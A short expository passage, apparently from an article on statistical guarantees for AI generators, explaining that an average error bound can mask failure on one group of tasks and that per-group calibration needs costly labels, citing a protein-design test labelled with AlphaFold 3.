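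An average guarantee can also hold when the system does badly on some groups of tasks. In the protein test, a rule that always returned a wrong design for one motif and never for the other nine would meet a 10% limit. An operator can calibrate each group separately, but then each group needs its own labelled runs. Hegazy and colleagues used AlphaFold 3 to label all 30 rounds of every run, or 9,000 designs per generator. Labelling that many is practical when the oracle is a program, but much less so when each label takes an hour of an expert's time.
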